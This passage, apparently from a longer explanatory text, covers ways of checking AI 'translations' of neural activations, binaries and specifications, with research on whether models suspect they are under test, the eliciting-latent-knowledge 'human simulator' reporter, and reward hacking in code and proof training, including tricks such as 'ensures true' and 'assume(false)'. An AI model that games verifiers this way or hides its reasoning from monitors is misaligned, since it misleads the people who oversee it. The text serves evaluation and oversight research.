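Investigators confirmed another prediction from the NLA's descriptions when they found the faulty training examples behind Claude's unprompted Russian replies. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" in the Russian case didn't stop the Russian reply, so that word wasn't the cause. In five transcripts where Claude switched to five different languages, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would switch to long before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

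In the rigged calculator case, the descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's 492. The researchers checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends in 91" were active across the original problem, before Claude had called the tool, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. The graph doesn't depend on the NLA's wording, so it provides separate evidence that supports the account of where 491 came from. It doesn't show whether Claude's silence about the conflict was deceptive.

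Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave two older Claude models a short description of each of these behaviors, with no NLA output, and asked for five possible causes. For the calculator, both models put the right cause first in all ten attempts. For the language switching, one model had the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other in six. The NLA's predictions were correct, but a good guesser could have made them without reading any activations. The NLA might still have helped investigators choose among the possible causes, which is a separate skill from coming up with them.

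### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Sometimes there is no record to check the translation against. For example, developers want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, since it may behave better if it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should affect this suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the description of any sampled token referred to a test.

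They first compared tests with ordinary use. The model counted as aware of being tested in only 2 of 50 real coding sessions (4%). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Next, they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being told that it was under test. Measured awareness rose when they pushed towards it and fell when they pushed away, on all six tests they sampled. Finally, they had Claude rewrite test prompts to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven rewritten tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

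All three results went the predicted way, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were unrelated to tests. But they don't separate "the model suspects a test" from "this text looks like a test", because rewriting the text to be more natural changes both. The steering result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the NLA reads the same activations that the researchers had just altered, so its descriptions could simply reflect the alteration. Both of the real coding sessions that counted as aware were conversations about designing tests.

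The researchers warn against treating a score of 20% as a 20% degree of belief. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the model expressed openly. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### When the transcript predicts just as well

The hardest test so far asks whether a description helps anyone predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds odd behavior in real conversations, edits the prompt, and reruns the model to see whether the behavior changes. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a function with this calculation:

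```
Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min
```

In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma's output incorrectly stated that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. The true range is 2 to 11. After `max` and `min` were renamed `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read the conversation for each of 1,294 proposed edits and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. In some runs, it could also use a tool that read Gemma's activations.

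| What Opus 4.8 could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into labeled features) | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. They didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA. More tool calls, better instructions, and a smaller target model (Qwen3-8B) made no difference.

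The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. The descriptions almost never connected the two. The NLA output explicitly named the cause for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behavior. The descriptions still made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one.

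*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found something similar. The researchers marked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then had a judge use the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had misled Qwen3-8B or the model would have made the same mistake anyway. Their improved NLA did better on most tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That can't be true in general, since Denamganaï's probe detected a hint's influence in an activation when the NLA's text didn't mention it.

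In a more favorable result from the same paper, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed something the model couldn't report when asked. But Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B did either way just by reading the text, so the NLA's advantage depends on whether such a model is available.

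In a post about their work, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviors they tested were simple, and that something like concealment may be easier to read from activations. NLAs and similar tools had also done well on models that researchers had trained to hide a habit or a secret, where an unusual concept appears that is not in the prompt. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues now regard causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. That seems right, because a statement such as "the model thought it had permission" reassures people only by implying that the model would have stopped without permission, and the tools failed to improve predictions of that kind.

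### Trying the original program, and other people's documents

When an AI translates a binary into source code that shows a buffer overflow, an analyst can test this by giving the original binary an oversized input and using a debugger to see which parts of memory change. If the input overwrites memory beyond the buffer, the flaw is real, even if the translation is wrong elsewhere. If the program doesn't crash, the flaw may still exist, because an overflow can damage memory without stopping the program.

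Predictions can test names, which comparing two programs can't do. If a function calculates `remaining_stock`, the code that calls it should deal with products or warehouses. If the binary instead prints the result after a dollar sign, under the heading "Available balance," the name is wrong.

Readers can check a translated letter or witness statement against other documents. If it names a hospital, a street and a date, they can look for a bill, a map or a phone record that agrees. Private papers are better for this than records of famous events. A language model may supply the correct date of a well-known earthquake from its training data even if the letter gives a different one, but it can't get the contents of a family's hospital bill that way.

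A failed prediction doesn't show whether the translation, the witness or the other document is wrong. In the Afghan asylum case, the translated "we" implied that the woman had companions, but her interviews contradicted this. The judge saw the contradiction and blamed her. When a prediction fails, the reader should go back to the source sentence first.

### Choosing predictions that separate rival translations

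One of Gemma's mistakes shows how a wrong explanation can predict well. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc." It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Gemma seemed to have thought of a celebrity. Both explanations predict the same reply, so collecting more such replies would not show which was right. Changing the default setting did, because "xqc" then disappeared.

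A translation that gets only the theme right can often make correct predictions. The drawings of horses would have fit several words for horse-like animals, and an NLA description that is right only about the topic of a conversation can still predict plenty about it. The reader should therefore write down the most plausible rival translation and look for something the two predict differently.

| Rival readings | Both predict | What would separate them |
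|---|---|---|
| The model suspects a test, or the text merely resembles one | Fewer mentions of tests after a natural rewrite | Real conversations about designing tests |
| The space for a name holds 64 characters, or 256 | A name of 1,000 characters overflows it | A name of 100 characters |
| A letter from 2014 says Friday, March 14, or Friday, November 14 | The date falls on a Friday | A dated hospital bill |

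Checking the weekday against a calendar can't reveal that a translation has confused March with November, because the two months always start on the same day of the week. The check is more useful for random errors, since a random date has only a one in seven chance of falling on the right weekday.

It helps to write down the prediction, and what would count as a failure, before looking at the evidence. Otherwise almost any bill can seem to fit almost any letter. The reader can also compare the same documents with a translation of a different letter about the same family. If that translation matches nearly as many of the names and places, the matches are weak evidence that the first translation is right.

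## What happens when translators are trained to pass the check

A check is useful when wrong translations tend to fail it. If a developer rewards an AI translator during training for passing the check, more of its wrong translations may pass. The reader then learns less from a pass, even if the translator has improved.

Suppose a decompiler gets 600 of 1,000 functions right, and 95% of its correct versions compile, compared with 30% of its wrong ones. The developer then trains it by reinforcement learning, rewarding code that compiles. The model learns to fix some real mistakes, so it now gets 700 functions right. But it also learns to supply missing declarations and matching types for functions whose logic is wrong, so 90% of its wrong versions now compile, along with 99% of the correct ones.

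| | Correct and compiles | Wrong but compiles | Chance that a function that compiles is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| After training | 693 | 270 | 72% |

The decompiler is better than it was, but an analyst who accepts everything that compiles now accepts 270 wrong functions instead of 120.

Training translators to pass a check can't make the check less reliable if no wrong translation can pass it. An exact byte match, for example, is equally good evidence of correct behavior before and after training. Most checks are less strict, so some wrong translations can pass them.

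### A reporter that says what people would believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described an extreme version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. To forecast this well, it has to predict what will happen in the vault, including whether a thief will put a screen in front of the camera.

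People can't read the predictor's activations, so they train a *reporter* to translate them into English answers to questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label correctly.

Two different reporters would do well on those examples. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and puts that into English. The *human simulator* looks only at the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

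| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft with a screen, which rips | A torn picture of a diamond | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft with a perfect screen | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenes, and both reporters get them all right, so they receive the same training score. If the fourth scene were added to the training data, people would label it "yes," and the direct translator would lose points for answering correctly.

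If the people rating a translation can't read the source, any translator can get the highest rating either by translating faithfully or by writing what the raters will find believable.

Christiano and colleagues proposed a series of remedies and tried to break each one. One remedy was to compare the reporter's answers across scenes. For example, two thefts might be nearly identical, except that the screen rips in the first and holds in the second. The human simulator reports a theft only in the first, and a person who sees both answers might find that suspicious. Training could penalize such inconsistencies.

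A bad reporter could also learn to look consistent. It would have to find a false story that satisfies every comparison a person can make, which is harder than judging one video at a time. But that difficulty depends mainly on how people reason, while honest translation gets harder as the predictor gets more complex. If the predictor is complex enough, the consistent false story could be easier to learn than honest translation. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from watertight, and thought that some consistency check might still favor the honest reporter.

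Nobody has solved the problem since. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it and proves two results about highly capable models. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, the model that scores best is the one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts, including the mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training based only on the model's behavior may still produce a model that predicts verdicts instead of an honest one.

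The second result shows only that a dishonest model is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out training that uses more than behavior, such as evidence from the model's internals, though Friedl and colleagues don't propose a method. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an approach that relies on generalization. During training, developers tell a language model how good the oversight is, from poor to better. When the model is in use, they ask it to answer as if the oversight were ideal. This might work, but only if the model extends the pattern in the right direction, which, according to the theorem, nobody can guarantee from behavior alone.

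The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on estimating a model's behavior from its weights. It once hoped to detect when an answer looks good for the wrong reasons, which would catch the human simulator. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, describes that idea as "mostly on the back burner," and nobody has yet turned it into a precise conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back in 2026 to lead the organization, gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

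### Rewarding code that compiles

The decompiler *SK2Decompile* shows how a practical reward can leave out the property that matters. It works in two stages. One model recovers the structure of a function, with placeholders such as `var1` and `field2` for the names, and a second model replaces the placeholders with meaningful names. After ordinary training on examples, the developers gave the first model this reward:

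- 0 if the code doesn't compile
- 1 plus the overlap in placeholders if it does

The overlap is the number of placeholders that appear in both the model's version and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either. It encourages the model to recover the right variables and data fields. Suppose the reference is the function that subtracts a fee from a balance:

```
int func1(int var1, int var2) {
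    return var1 - var2;
}
```

Three possible outputs would earn these rewards:

| Body of the function | Behavior | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `return var1 - var2;` | Right | 2 |
| `return var2 - var1;` | Wrong | 2 |
| `int var3 = var1 - var2; return var3;` | Right | 1.75 |

The version that subtracts the balance from the fee gets full marks. The last version is correct but loses a quarter of a point because it has a harmless extra variable, so only three of the four placeholders match.

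The second model is rewarded for how similar its finished code is in meaning to the original source, as measured by an embedding model. This doesn't test the code's behavior either. The developers considered rewarding code that passes tests, but decided that writing tests for real programs and recreating the environments they run in would often take too many resources.

The reward still helped. The first model's output passed more tests after reinforcement learning, up from 62.6% to 68.8% on one collection and from 47.3% to 57.1% on another. Passing tests was not part of the reward, so this is good evidence that the model got better at recovering programs, not just at producing code that compiles.

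Passing the tests doesn't show that they were thorough. As Liu and colleagues point out, neither reward measures whether a function matches the original on inputs outside the supplied examples, and `decode6` passed all its tests even though it put a cell in a row that doesn't exist. The researchers tested only the finished system, so their divergence rates can't show how much of the divergence came from the rewards. LLM4Decompile, which its developers trained only to reproduce the reference source, also diverges often.

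### Specifications that ask for too little

A program verifier seems like a safer reward, because training can't make it accept a program that breaks its specification unless the verifier has a bug or a loophole. But if the specification is too weak, a model can earn the reward with a program that meets it without doing what its users need.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing Dafny programs that verify. The specification for one task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number could pass. Some other prompts accidentally included a helper function that already met the specification, and the model could earn the full reward by returning that function's result. During training, the model's programs quickly became short and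 nearly identical. The researchers also gave partial credit for code that built but didn't verify, and the model drifted towards templates that would build.

Those specifications came with the tasks. A model that writes its own specification can choose one that is easy to meet, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that weakened specifications appear in practice. In Dafny, the line `ensures true` requires nothing of the program, so every program satisfies it. A model might learn to write such lines because, as *SpecRL* (2026) explains, an empty specification that verifies can earn more reward than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* therefore gives no reward for such specifications, or for answers that alter the program or add assumptions to get past the verifier.

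That rule catches `ensures true`, but a list of forbidden phrases won't catch a specification that requires only that the result not be negative. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) tests for weak specifications directly. It translates Dafny programs into Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust. For each translated specification, a language model makes up to 32 attempts to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of these programs passes verification, the system discards the translation.

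For a sorting program, this test would catch any specification satisfied by an empty list or a list of zeros. It would probably miss one that requires the right values but not the right number of each, because no trivial program meets it. So passing the test shows that a specification isn't very weak, but not that it is right.

AlphaVerus also shows how quickly a trick can spread. It gives its model verified translations from earlier rounds as examples to imitate, without retraining it. Aggarwal and colleagues ran it on 100 programs without the filters. One early translation contained `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier assume something impossible, so that any program passes. The model imitated the example and soon used the line in all its programs. When the researchers blocked that trick, others appeared, including trivial specifications and a setting that permits infinite loops.

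Comparing the model's specification with a trusted one closes more of these gaps. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a reward that a model earns only if its specification is at least as strong as a reference, meaning that it accepts every input the reference accepts and its guarantees imply the reference's guarantees. "The output is in order" doesn't imply "the output is in order and has the same items as the input," so a model that wrote the first when the reference was the second would earn no reward. This works in training, where developers can collect references, but a user who already had a trusted specification wouldn't need the model to write one.

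### More training, better scores, worse explanations

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Bazzani and Mossing, measures how the reward and the usefulness of translations diverge during training when the translated artifacts are neural activations. It follows 12 training runs of NLAs for Qwen3-8B, each with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on the usual reconstruction reward.

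Every evaluation improved dramatically in the first 100 rounds. After that, the results diverged:

| What the descriptions should reveal | After round 100 |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model is keeping | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept the researchers added to the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Little change |
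| The age group of a blog's author | Little change |
| A plausible method behind the model's answer to a math problem | Declined |
| The period in which someone wrote a book | Declined |

The reconstruction score kept rising throughout training, so someone who used it to decide when to stop would have chosen an NLA that was worse at explaining mathematical answers than an earlier version.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help an auditor may be displaced by details that help the reconstructor more. In the extreme case, an NLA could repeat the text that produced the activation, which would tell a reviewer who already has the transcript nothing new. One experimental version, which received activations from 12 neighboring tokens, copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor trained on the last 12 tokens of the text,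 with no description at all, reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below the full system's 0.8. Copying is therefore an easy way to score well, although it didn't noticeably hurt the experimental version's results on most evaluations.

An explanation optimized against a reconstruction score can hide false claims from that score, sometimes as a private code.

Translators can also be rewarded for true claims, as Bazzani and Mossing did for 50 extra rounds at the end of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with four possible continuations, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA got worse at detecting concepts the researchers had added.

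Opus 4.8 also graded the claims afterwards, so some of the gain may reflect what Opus accepts rather than what is true. A different grader would have given stronger evidence. Opus was also instructed to ignore claims it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The extra reward therefore gives readers little reason to trust the claims they most want to rely on, such as a claim that a model knew its answer was false.

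An earlier attempt to penalize false claims throughout training reduced them, but apparently by making the NLA vague. One source text announced an event run by a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA penalized throughout training placed it in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement," which is hard to fault but gives the reader almost no information. Anyone who measures the accuracy of descriptions should also count their specific, correct claims, because an NLA can otherwise seem to improve by saying less.

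### Keeping one check out of training

Training on checks often improves the translator, but developers should keep at least one check out of training, and it should differ in kind from the ones they reward. For example, they can reward a decompiler for code that compiles and hold back a comparison of behavior on generated inputs, or reward an NLA for reconstruction and test its claims against the source text.

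Developers also have to avoid using the check to choose which version to release. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a decompiler, each of which gets 80% of functions right, and tests each one on 100 functions. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. Although nobody trained on the test, that score overstates the version's accuracy because the developer picked the version with the highest score. On 100 new functions, the same version would score about 80% on average.

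A held-out check therefore needs fresh material: new inputs for programs, new planted errors for reviewers, and documents written after the model's training ended. But fresh examples don't fix a blind spot in the check itself. The human simulator would pass any number of new scenes if the same people labeled them from the same camera. Testing the simulator requires a different source of evidence, such as someone who walks into the vault and looks at the pedestal.

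When the held-out check finds a problem, the developer will be tempted to add that check to the training. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that penalizing bad behavior may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. If the developer trains on the check, a later pass is weaker evidence that the problem is gone, and the developer needs a new held-out check.

People who buy or download a translator can't control any of this, but they can ask which checks the supplier used as rewards, to filter the training data, and to decide on the release. They should also ask which model judged the translations, since a reader who checks the output with the same model is repeating the supplier's test. A high score on a check used as a reward may reflect real improvement, but the reader needs other evidence to tell.

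If the supplier won't answer, the reader can estimate how often translations that pass the supplier's check are wrong. They can take a random sample of 100 that passed and test them in a different way, for example by running the recovered functions and the originals on the same new inputs. If 25 are wrong, about a quarter of all the translations that passed are wrong, regardless of the score the supplier advertises.
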